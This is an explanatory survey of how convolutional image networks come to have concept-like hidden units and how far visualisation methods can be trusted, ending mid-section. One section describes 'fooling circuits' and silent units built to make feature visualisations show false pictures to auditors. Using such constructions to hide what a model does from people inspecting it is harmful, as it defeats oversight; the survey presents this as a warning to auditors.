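# Concept-like features in convolutional image networks: the evidence, how they form, and the divide-and-conquer account

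## Convolutional networks, hidden units and the claim that they learn concepts

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in an image and gives a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "lamp" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through several layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers call the parts of these layers hidden units, because their values are neither the input nor the output. Training determines what each hidden unit responds to, using only images and their correct labels. Although nobody specifies these responses in advance, researchers who examine trained networks often find units that respond to edges, stripes, wheels or dogs' heads. Such a unit is a concept-like feature, meaning that its response tracks something people have a word for. Whether it also functions as that concept inside the network is a separate question, and one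 that is central to much of the research on these units.

Convolutional networks became the standard tool for image recognition after the 2012 ImageNet competition, where one of them almost halved the error rates of the best rival methods (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review, *Deep learning*). *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), dates the dominance of convolutional networks to roughly 2012 to 2020. From 2021, transformers, a design that first succeeded on language, took over. Most of the classic experiments on concept-like features date from the earlier period and describe networks that are no longer the leading kind.

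### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides filters, which are small sets of weights, over these grids. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. The total is the filter's pre-activation at that position.

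Take an image with a single grid of brightness values, no bias, and a filter of 3 by 3 weights that lies over a patch with a bright left side and a dark right side:

```
   filter           patch
  1   0  -1        9   9   1
  1   0  -1        9   9   1
  1   0  -1        9   9   1
```

Each row contributes (1 × 9) + (0 × 9) + (−1 × 1) = 8, so the three rows give 24. If every row of the image is 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, the results at the filter's four positions across the image are 0, 24, 24 and 0. The filter gives 0 on plain areas and horizontal edges because the left and right ends of each row it covers are equal. Reversing this vertical edge, so that the dark side is on the left, gives −24.

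Next the layer applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The 24 stays and the −24 becomes 0. Together, the filter and ReLU detect vertical edges that are bright on the left. Detecting edges that are bright on the right requires another filter with the signs reversed.

The grid of results, one for each position, is an activation map, and each filter produces one such map, or channel. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer below. (Some authors count each position in a channel as a neuron of its own.)

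Li and colleagues work through the sizes for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A 5 by 5 filter spans all three colours, so it has 75 weights and a bias, and it fits in 28 by 28 positions. Six filters give six maps. A second layer of ten 5 by 5 filters, each spanning all six maps, outputs ten maps of 24 by 24.

Second-layer filters act on the channels produced by the first layer rather than on colours. As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains, each input map gets its own grid of weights, and the layer adds the results position by position. A second-layer unit can therefore give positive weight to one lower channel and negative weight to another, and so respond to an arrangement of simpler features. This also makes later units harder to study. A first-layer filter's weights apply directly to colours, so they form a small picture of what the filter responds to. To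 interpret a later filter's weights, researchers must first work out what the units they apply to mean.

Depth also widens the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a unit's value at one position. With filters of width K and a step of one pixel, L layers give a receptive field 1 + L(K − 1) pixels across, so three layers of 3 by 3 filters reach 7 pixels. A network would need 112 such layers to span an image 224 pixels wide, so designers shrink the maps along the way. One method is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, so a block that holds 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. Pooling has no weights to learn, and it makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in a feature's position.

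At the end of the network, one or more fully connected layers turn the last set of activations into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. LeCun and colleagues show the scores for a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog. The network gave 16 to Samoyed, 5.7 to papillon, 2.7 to Pomeranian and 0.4 to white wolf.

### How training sets the weights

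Karpathy's Stanford course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe every layer as a differentiable function from one block of activations to the next. Training depends on this, because it uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in any weight would affect the final scores.

The weights start at random values. The network scores a small batch of labelled images, and a loss function condenses its errors into one number, L. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

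$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The procedure repeats with fresh batches until the average loss stops falling.

Backpropagation is the method for computing all these gradients. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the loss and working back through the layers. Suppose that unit j receives values xᵢ through weights wᵢⱼ, has pre-activation zⱼ and gives out aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). Then

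$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}'(z_j) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}$$

The last factor is the effect of the unit's output on the loss, which backpropagation has already computed from the layers above. The middle factor is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an image that leaves the unit at zero has no influence on the unit's incoming weights at that step. In a convolutional layer the same weight is used at every position, so its gradient is the sum of this product over all positions.

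*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a small demonstration of learning an edge detector. Its image is white with a black band down the middle, and a hand-made filter with the two weights 1 and −1 marks the band's edges. The chapter then trains a new filter, starting from random weights, to reproduce that output. After ten steps of gradient descent, in one run, the weights are 1.04 and −0.93. This shows that gradient descent can find an edge detector when it is given the correct output at every position. But an image classifier is trained only on the label of the whole image, with no correct outputs given for its hidden units, so any edge or wheel detector must emerge because it helps to lower the loss.

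### The networks and image collections

A handful of networks and datasets recur throughout the research.

- **AlexNet** (2012) is the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.
- **VGG** (2014) is a deeper, uniform stack of layers with 3 by 3 filters.
- **InceptionV1** (2014), also known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and has over 5,000 channels by the count in the book chapter *Learned Features*.
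- **ResNet** (2015) adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it; its most common version has 50 layers, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*.
- **MNIST** is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits.
- **CIFAR** consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or a hundred (CIFAR-100).
- **ImageNet**, in its competition form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects.
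- **Places** sorts photographs by scene, such as kitchen or street, into 205 or 365 classes depending on the version.

### The claim and its parts

Hidden units are usually said to detect more complex features in deeper layers. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that first-layer features typically mark edges, the second layer picks out arrangements of edges, the third "may assemble" these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers "would detect" whole objects. Their wording is rightly more tentative for the deeper layers. Li and colleagues also report that first-layer filters often detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper layers are harder to visualise and tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters.

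In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) separates three claims that this story conflates: that networks perform well, that they learn human concepts in order to do so, and that they store those concepts in single units. Freiesleben accepts the first, finds mixed evidence for the second and thinks the evidence for the third is very weak.

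The separation matters because good performance does not establish the rest. Freiesleben describes a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on the shape of the object, or on shoelaces, which people also use as a cue. It could also rely on a fine texture typical of sweaters that no one attends to, or on a background colour that happens to go with shoes in the training photographs. Any of these could yield high accuracy on similar photographs, but only the first two involve anything a person would recognise as a concept for the task.

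A learned concept doesn't have to be represented by a single unit. *Learned Features* describes two extremes. In a fully "disentangled" network, one channel might detect skyscrapers and another dog snouts. In a fully "entangled" network, no single channel detects snouts, and all the channels contribute to recognising them.

In the second arrangement, for example, a wheel in the image might drive unit A to 2 and unit B to 1, while a dog's head drives A to 1 and B to 2. Each unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and neither would look like a wheel detector. But the combination 2A − B equals 3 for the wheel and 0 for the dog's head. Researchers call such a weighted combination a direction. The next layer can use it because that layer's filters compute weighted sums. Someone who inspected A and B one at a time would miss this wheel feature, even though it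 is available to the network.

There are good reasons to expect concepts to be spread over several units to some extent. LeCun and colleagues point out that n on-or-off features allow 2ⁿ combinations, including some that never occurred in training. Bengio and colleagues, the same three authors writing later, treat concepts as patterns of activity over many units. They see generalisation as the main benefit, because what the network learns about one concept carries over to others with similar patterns. So the researchers who gave the best-known statement of the edges-to-objects story did not tie it to single units. Freiesleben names Chris Olah and colleagues, who have examined large numbers of individual units, as perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units represent concepts.

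### When a unit represents a concept

Freiesleben complains that machine-learning researchers rarely say what they mean by "represents", and proposes that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two criteria.

- **Coactivation.** The part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role.** Removing or altering the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

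A supposed wheel unit meets the first criterion if it responds strongly to wheels of many kinds and weakly to other things. To test the second, the researcher switches the unit off, which is called an ablation, and measures how the network's performance changes. If the unit plays the role of "wheel", the network should get worse at recognising cars and bicycles but do about as well as before on cats.

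Either criterion can hold without the other. A unit that responds to asphalt will be active in most photographs of wheels because cars stand on roads. A unit may also respond reliably to wheels while the layers above give it almost no weight. Conversely, switching off a unit may damage car recognition because the unit responds to shiny paint rather than wheels. Pictures of what excites a unit and measurements of how well its response overlaps with labelled objects provide evidence only about coactivation.

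The criteria can be met to different degrees, since Freiesleben regards perfect representation as "clearly the exception". They also apply to any part of a model, including a group of units or a direction. If ten units respond to wheels, ablating one may change very little. That is evidence against that unit representing the concept alone, but the ten together might still satisfy both criteria.

### Why single units should mean anything

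Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, raise a question that comes before any of these tests, which is why a single neuron should come to respond to anything a person could name. Some learning methods, such as Hebbian learning, apply the same local rule at every neuron. Gradient descent, a general method for minimising a function, instead treats the network as one function with many adjustable numbers. The division of those numbers into neurons plays no part in the rule.

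The formula for the gradient reduces the puzzle but does not remove it. The learning rule does not refer to units, but the function it differentiates is built out of them. For a given image (and, in a convolutional layer, a given position), the gradients of all the weights that feed one unit share the same last two factors, so those weights receive a common signal about whether the unit's output should rise or fall. ReLU also acts on each unit separately, not on mixtures of units. Gradient descent can therefore shape each unit as a whole, but this does not explain why the result should resemble a wheel or a head.

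One answer is the divide-and-conquer account, which Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer proposed after observing the neurons of a small, fully connected network during training on MNIST. On this account, each unit comes to handle a subset of the images that it can separate well, other units in the layer handle the rest, and later layers combine the partial solutions. They suggest that ReLU helps by cancelling a unit's training signal from images that give it a negative pre-activation.

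## Evidence from pictures of what excites a unit

Researchers can display a network's first-layer filters as small images. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes them as detectors for edges and stripes at various angles and for blobs that contrast one colour with its opposite.

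Printing the weights of deeper units reveals little, so researchers collect the image patches that excite a unit most, project its activation back to the pixels, or optimise an image until the unit responds strongly.

### Collecting the patches that excite a unit most

The researcher runs a large set of images through the trained network, records the unit's highest activation in each and sorts the images by that value. The researcher then crops each of the top images to the unit's receptive field and displays the patches side by side, often nine at a time.

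Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, applied this to a network almost identical to AlexNet. For channel 151 of its fifth convolutional layer, the top nine patches all show human faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces. They also built a tool that displays every activation map live while a camera films the scene, and used it to find that the channel also responds to the faces of cats and lions, and keeps responding when a face changes in size, pose or lighting. The nine patches had suggested too narrow a description because they were drawn from about 1.3 million training images and so showed only the very top of the channel's range.

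Patches can also mislead because objects occur together. If a unit's top patches show dogs with tennis balls, as in an example from *Learned Features*, we cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both.

Top patches also do not show how reliably a unit responds to what they depict. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) measured this in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, which few early studies did. They trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct each frame from its own hidden activations, under a penalty that favoured sparse activity. It was not strictly convolutional because, although each unit took input from only a small region of the layer below, units at different positions did not share weights.

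Le and colleagues then searched the network for the unit that best separated 13,026 photographs of faces from about 24,000 other images. They took the unit's 48 strongest test images, together with an optimised image, as confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face. The unit classified 81.7% of the test images correctly with the best threshold on its activation. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. The unit therefore carried information about faces, but it misclassified nearly one image in five, and nobody could have learned that error rate from the 48 strongest images.

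The same search found a unit that detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with about 77%, compared with the same 64.8% for guessing. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%. This is good evidence that the face unit became selective because of faces in the training images. It also shows that such units can form without class labels, at least in a network of this kind.

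### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to separate the part of a patch that excites a unit from whatever surrounds it. Their deconvolutional network needs no training of its own, because it runs the operations of the trained network in reverse:

1. Run an image through the network and choose one activation. Set all the other activations in that layer to zero.
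2. Undo any pooling. During step 1, the method records where the largest value in each block was. If a block held 1, 1, 5 and 6, whatever value comes back down from above goes to the place where the 6 was, and the other three places receive zero.
3. Apply ReLU, so that no value is negative.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the positions in the layer below that contribute to it, in proportion to the weights.
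5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, layer by layer, until the values are pixels.

The result looks like a small piece of the original image in which some structures stand out and others have faded. It depends on the image as well as the unit, because the recorded positions come from that image. Zeiler and Fergus therefore showed nine projections for each channel, each beside the image patch it came from.

They trained a modified AlexNet on ImageNet and displayed a random subset of channels from layers 2 to 5. This is where the familiar sequence from edges to textures to parts first appeared in a network of this type:

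| Layer | What the projections show |
|---|---|
| 2 | corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | textures, such as mesh patterns, and text |
| 4 | parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Zeiler and Fergus chose the channels at random, which guards against picking only the most striking ones. However, the names are their own interpretations of selected examples, and they did not count how many channels in each layer fit the description.

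The nine patches for one channel in layer 5 seem to have little in common, because their foreground objects differ. The projections highlight the grass behind the objects. Someone with only the patches might have dismissed the channel as meaningless.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded a channel's total activation at each position. Activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that stood out in the projection. They concluded that the projection shows the structure that stimulates the channel. The check supports this conclusion about the structure's location, but it cannot confirm that the channel responds to the particular pattern in the projection, because the square hides everything in a region at once. Later proofs and experiments challenged the claim about the pattern.

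The same experiment also showed that what excites a channel can differ from what the network relies on to classify an image. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in layer 5 responded to text on the bodywork, but the score for the correct class dropped most when the square covered a wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog. The network combines many channels, and the most active one need not decide the label.

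### Optimising an image

The third method needs no photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) credits the core idea to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The method uses the same calculus as training, but holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Starting from random noise, the researcher computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the chosen unit's activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. This is called gradient ascent because it aims to increase a value. Researchers call the finished image a feature visualisation.

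Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a_i(x) - R(x) \big)$$

where x is the image, aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. To picture a whole channel, the researcher adds up its activations at all positions and maximises the sum. In practice Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that makes the image slightly more natural after every step:

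$$x \leftarrow r\left( x + \eta \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

A single edge filter shows why some restraint is necessary. Take the 3 by 3 filter with 1, 0 and −1 in every row, let zero stand for average brightness, and maximise the pre-activation. This is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is simply the filter w. Every step brightens the left column and darkens the right one, without limit. Now let r shrink all the pixels by a fraction θ after each step. The patch settles at

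$$x = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,\eta\, w$$

With η = 1 and θ = 0.1, the image is nine times the filter, so each row is 9, 0, −9. It shows a vertical edge that is bright on the left, the pattern the filter detects.

For a deeper unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, and shrinking the pixel values is not enough. Without further constraints, the image fills with fine, repetitive patterns that look like noise to a person but excite the unit strongly. The objective doesn't require the image to resemble a photograph, and the network was trained only on photographs. These patterns seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

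The reason the patterns are so fine-grained is less certain. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. They found that the five first-layer edge filters that detect the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five that detect the finest. To use both kinds of information, second-layer units may need much larger weights on the fine-pattern filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights on the way to the pixels, so it would favour fine detail. *Feature Visualization* points to another likely cause. Pooling, and filters that move more than one pixel at a time, treat neighbouring pixels unequally, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

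Yosinski and colleagues used four operations to suppress the noise. One shrinks all pixel values, another blurs the image, a third sets pixels close to average to zero, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the unit's activation. Blurring reduces fine noise but also removes real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied partly on moving the image at random. Before each step they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after such a shift, whereas a curve or an eye still excites the unit. They also adjusted the image as a mixture of waves rather than pixel by pixel, which slows the growth of fine detail.

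Some of what makes a picture recognisable may come from these constraints rather than from the unit. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the images and kept four combinations that gave recognisable results, which favours pictures people can read. But they used one of the four for all the hidden units they published, and none of the operations contains any information about beetles or wheels. When an optimised image shows a beetle whose structure extends over more than 100 pixels, the beetle must come from the network. The constraint is more likely to supply content of its own when it is of a third kind, in which a second network trained on photographs generates the image. Those visualisations are the most lifelike, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts of them come from the network under study.

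Optimised images broadly match the sequence that Zeiler and Fergus reported. Yosinski and colleagues recognised edges, corners, wheels, eyes, shoulders, faces and bottles in their images, and found more complex and varied patterns in later layers. They also noted that some features correspond to no natural part. *Learned Features* states that many visualisations cannot be interpreted at all.

### One unit in several pictures

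Unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1, shows how much the description of a unit can depend on the picture used. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first optimised a single image to excite the unit. The image contained a pair of eyes under downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads.

They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had a fur-like texture. This suggested that the unit responds to that texture. They compared this hypothesis with real photographs that excite the unit, which broadly supported it. One photograph showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit, so "dog head detector", a natural label after the first picture, would have been wrong.

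Sometimes the extra pictures do not lead to a better single description. For unit 55 in mixed4e, a later layer, they show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The unit is polysemantic, and *Feature Visualization* suggests, based on cases like this, that single units may not be the right parts to interpret.

Top patches can hide such a mixture completely. Channel 2 of the fifth layer in the network of Yosinski and colleagues responds most strongly to dogs' faces, and its top nine patches contain no flowers. But the live display showed the channel also responding to flowers printed on a blanket, and its optimised images contain traces of flowers. An analysis limited to the nine patches, or to their projections, would have missed the response to flowers.

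Researchers can also optimise an image to push a unit's pre-activation as far below zero as possible. For unit 484 in mixed4d, *Learned Features* shows wheels in the image that maximises the pre-activation and something with eyes in the image that minimises it. The second image shows what suppresses the unit. It would be a mistake to call the unit an eye detector, because ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, and the layers above therefore receive the same output from this unit for eyes as for anything else that makes its pre-activation negative.

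A correct description of what excites a unit does not establish what the network uses the unit for. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) make this distinction in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. For a given photograph, they replaced the list of unit numbers and activations with a list of feature visualisations, sorted by how active each unit was. Many of the pictures resembled floppy ears, dog snouts or fur. The network, InceptionV1, has several floppy-ear units that seem to differ in the length and droop of the ears and in what surrounds them. They chose InceptionV1 because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so other networks may not yield such readable lists.

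*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a separate calculation to estimate whether the floppy-ear units helped the network to recognise a Labrador. It multiplies each unit's activation by the rate at which the Labrador score would rise if that activation rose slightly. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.5 would get credit for 1.5 points of the score. The paper presents this as a simple approximation and acknowledges doubts about methods of this kind. The calculation assumes that the rate would stay the same if the activation fell to zero, which may not be true when several layers with ReLU lie between the unit and the score.

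## Tests of whether those pictures can be trusted

Some researchers suspect that concept-like features are artefacts of the methods used to see them. They could mean any of three things. What people recognise in a picture may come from the method rather than the unit. It may come from the viewer, who sees a wheel in an ambiguous shape or publishes only the units that look like something. Or the picture may be accurate, but only about the few inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Evidence for one of these problems may not be evidence for the others.

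### Projections that copy the image

The deconvolutional projections of Zeiler and Fergus are the clearest case of a method adding its own content. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compares them with the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which also send a value back through the network to the pixels. The methods differ in when they let this value through a ReLU. The plain gradient lets it through only if the ReLU's pre-activation was positive when the network processed the image. Deconvolution ignores the pre-activation and lets the value through only if the value itself is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions.

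| Pre-activation | Returning value | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nie and colleagues first analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class score it starts from. Because such a network has learned nothing, a picture of what it has learned should look like noise.

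A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows why. Suppose the random filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two pass the condition on the pre-activation, because the other two give negative values on this patch. The condition on the returning value removes negative multipliers, so these two filters add up instead of cancelling. If their multipliers are equal, their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. Under the plain gradient, the multipliers are negative as often as positive, so the result is noise. Under deconvolution, all four filters contribute, and their average is (0, 0).

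Deconvolution alone therefore does not copy the image, but deconvolution with max pooling does. Zeiler and Fergus's procedure records the position of the largest value in each pooling block and returns values only to those positions. Because the largest value usually had a positive pre-activation, this has nearly the same effect as checking the pre-activation. Nie and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a three-layer network with random weights, deconvolution produced noise without pooling and a recognisable cat with it. In a VGG network with random weights, the projections reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

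Training does change the result, because trained filters respond weakly or not at all to some patches, such as those without edges, and these parts fade from the picture. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. In a trained VGG network, they found that the projection hardly changed when they started from a different class score. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient changed greatly, but the deconvolutional and guided pictures stayed almost the same.

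These proofs concern projections that start from a class score, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from one activation in a convolutional layer. The insensitivity to class arises partly in the fully connected layers, so the channels in layer 5 would not necessarily all yield the same projection. But the method can copy sharp fur or lettering from the photograph, so seeing these in a projection is not evidence that the channel has learned them. The projection is better evidence of which part of the image activated the channel, and Zeiler and Fergus could check this by covering regions of the image. Their sequence from edges to objects also rests on the photographs they displayed beside the projections, and the copying does not affect those photographs.

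### Networks altered to give false pictures

Optimised images start from noise, so they cannot copy a photograph in this way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a "fooling circuit" in InceptionV1 that changes a unit's feature visualisation without changing how the unit responds to photographs.

Suppose that unit F in the last layer responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The circuit adds a small classifier, E, which looks at the input and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimisation procedure. It then combines the three values:

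$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

Here k is larger than any value of D or F. Suppose k = 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 20 and D = 1. Since E = 1, B is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and C is ReLU(20 + 100 − 100) = 20, so the new unit A gives 20, the same as F. During optimisation E = 0, so C is ReLU(F − 100) = 0 and B equals D, and A behaves like the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly.

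The classifier can easily tell optimised images from photographs because the two look different at every stage of optimisation, from the initial noise to the finished picture. It was right on 99.49% of held-out images. Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, which gave each unit another unit's visualisation. This reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

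Their other method needs no classifier. It works because optimisation usually drives a unit far beyond the highest activation that any photograph produces. They added a second, "silent" unit with a strongly negative bias to each of the 512 units in a middle layer of a ResNet. The silent unit outputs zero for photographs, so the layer works as before. When optimisation pushes the activation high enough, the silent unit switches on and steers the image towards a pattern the experimenters chose. All 512 visualisations became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

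Geirhos and colleagues present both constructions as proofs of concept. Ordinary training does not install a detector for optimised images, and nothing in these experiments suggests that such a detector produced the dog and wheel pictures of the previous section. The practical warning is for auditors of networks that someone else trained and might have altered. Using the photographs that activate a unit most instead of optimised images does not remove the risk. Geirhos and colleagues note that Nanfack and colleagues (2024) found a way to manipulate a unit's top photographs while leaving its feature visualisation unchanged.

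### How an unaltered network processes optimised images

In the fooling circuit, photographs and optimised images activate the same unit through different paths. Geirhos and colleagues next tested whether something similar happens in an ordinary InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer because it is known in advance what these units should respond to. The unit for "airplane" should respond to aeroplanes, and a good optimised image for it should excite roughly the same earlier units as photographs of aeroplanes do.

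They took ten classes at random and made ten feature visualisations for each. At every layer they then compared the activations caused by two images, using a rank correlation, which is high when the values that are large for one image are also large for the other. The final score places each optimised image on a scale between two kinds of photograph pairs:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{optimised}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

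Here r(same) and r(different) are the average correlations between photographs of the same class and of different classes, and r(optimised) is the correlation between an optimised image and photographs of its own class. If these were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, for example, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the network processes an optimised image of an aeroplane like a photograph of an aeroplane. A score of 0 means it processes the optimised image and aeroplane photographs no more similarly than photographs of different classes, such as an aeroplane and a cat.

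The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. To check whether any unfamiliar image would score this low, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs from the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers.

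This is the best evidence that the method affects optimised images even when nobody has tampered with the network. An optimised image can activate the right unit through a path in the network that photographs do not use, so it is a poor guide to how the earlier layers recognise an aeroplane. However, the test covered only last-layer units in one network, not the hidden units whose pictures made feature visualisation famous. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so part of the gap may come from layout, if an optimised image repeats a motif across the frame while a photograph shows one object against a background.

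Even a picture that passed the check could mislead. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass, but would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Photographs that excite a unit pass automatically because they are natural images, so they are a useful control for optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using the two together.

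### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If viewers read features into the pictures, the pictures should be of little use for predicting how a unit responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the laboratory with channels from many layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that excite a channel strongly and nine that give it very low activations. They then chose which of two new photographs excites the channel more, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

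In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the example images were optimised. With photographs, intended only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without examples they scored close to chance, so the examples gave them information about the channels that they could not have guessed from what networks usually look for.

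A second experiment, with 23 people, repeated the comparison and found a wider gap: accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. When participants saw only one exciting image, accuracy was 64% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph. Many publications show one optimised image per unit, which was the least informative of these formats.

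Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published units are an unrepresentative selection. They compared channels that looked especially interpretable, most of them picked out by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, with channels chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result counts against the idea that only a few showpiece units are predictable.

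Participants could predict a channel's response by matching fur with fur, or yellow stripes with yellow stripes, without being able to name the feature or knowing what the channel contributes to the network. Borowski and colleagues were themselves often surprised that people had found the correct photograph, and could not explain how. Participants also disagreed widely about whether the optimised images looked intuitive.

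#### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Defenders of feature visualisation have claimed that optimisation isolates whatever causes a unit's response, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur together, such as dogs and tennis balls. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excites the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to the dog and not the ball should choose the copy in which the dog is visible.

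The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, each of whom saw one kind of example image. Their accuracy hardly depended on which kind it was:

| Example images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| optimised images | 67% |
| photographs, blurred photographs with one clear patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66–67% |

Optimised images helped, but not measurably more than photographs, even though this was the task that should have suited them best. Much of the success was also possible without any knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is correct about 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied region. Two of the experimenters took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' scores.

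Accuracy varied widely between units. One unit that apparently responds to yellow and black was easy to predict, while accuracy for most was close to chance or a little above it. A square of fixed size may cover only part of a feature, or two features at once. This limits how precisely anyone could have answered, but it applies equally to every kind of example image, so it does not explain why optimised images gave no advantage.

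#### Other networks and later measurements

Researchers refined feature visualisation on InceptionV1. To test whether larger or newer networks have clearer units, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski's task with nine networks and 767 units, collecting over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

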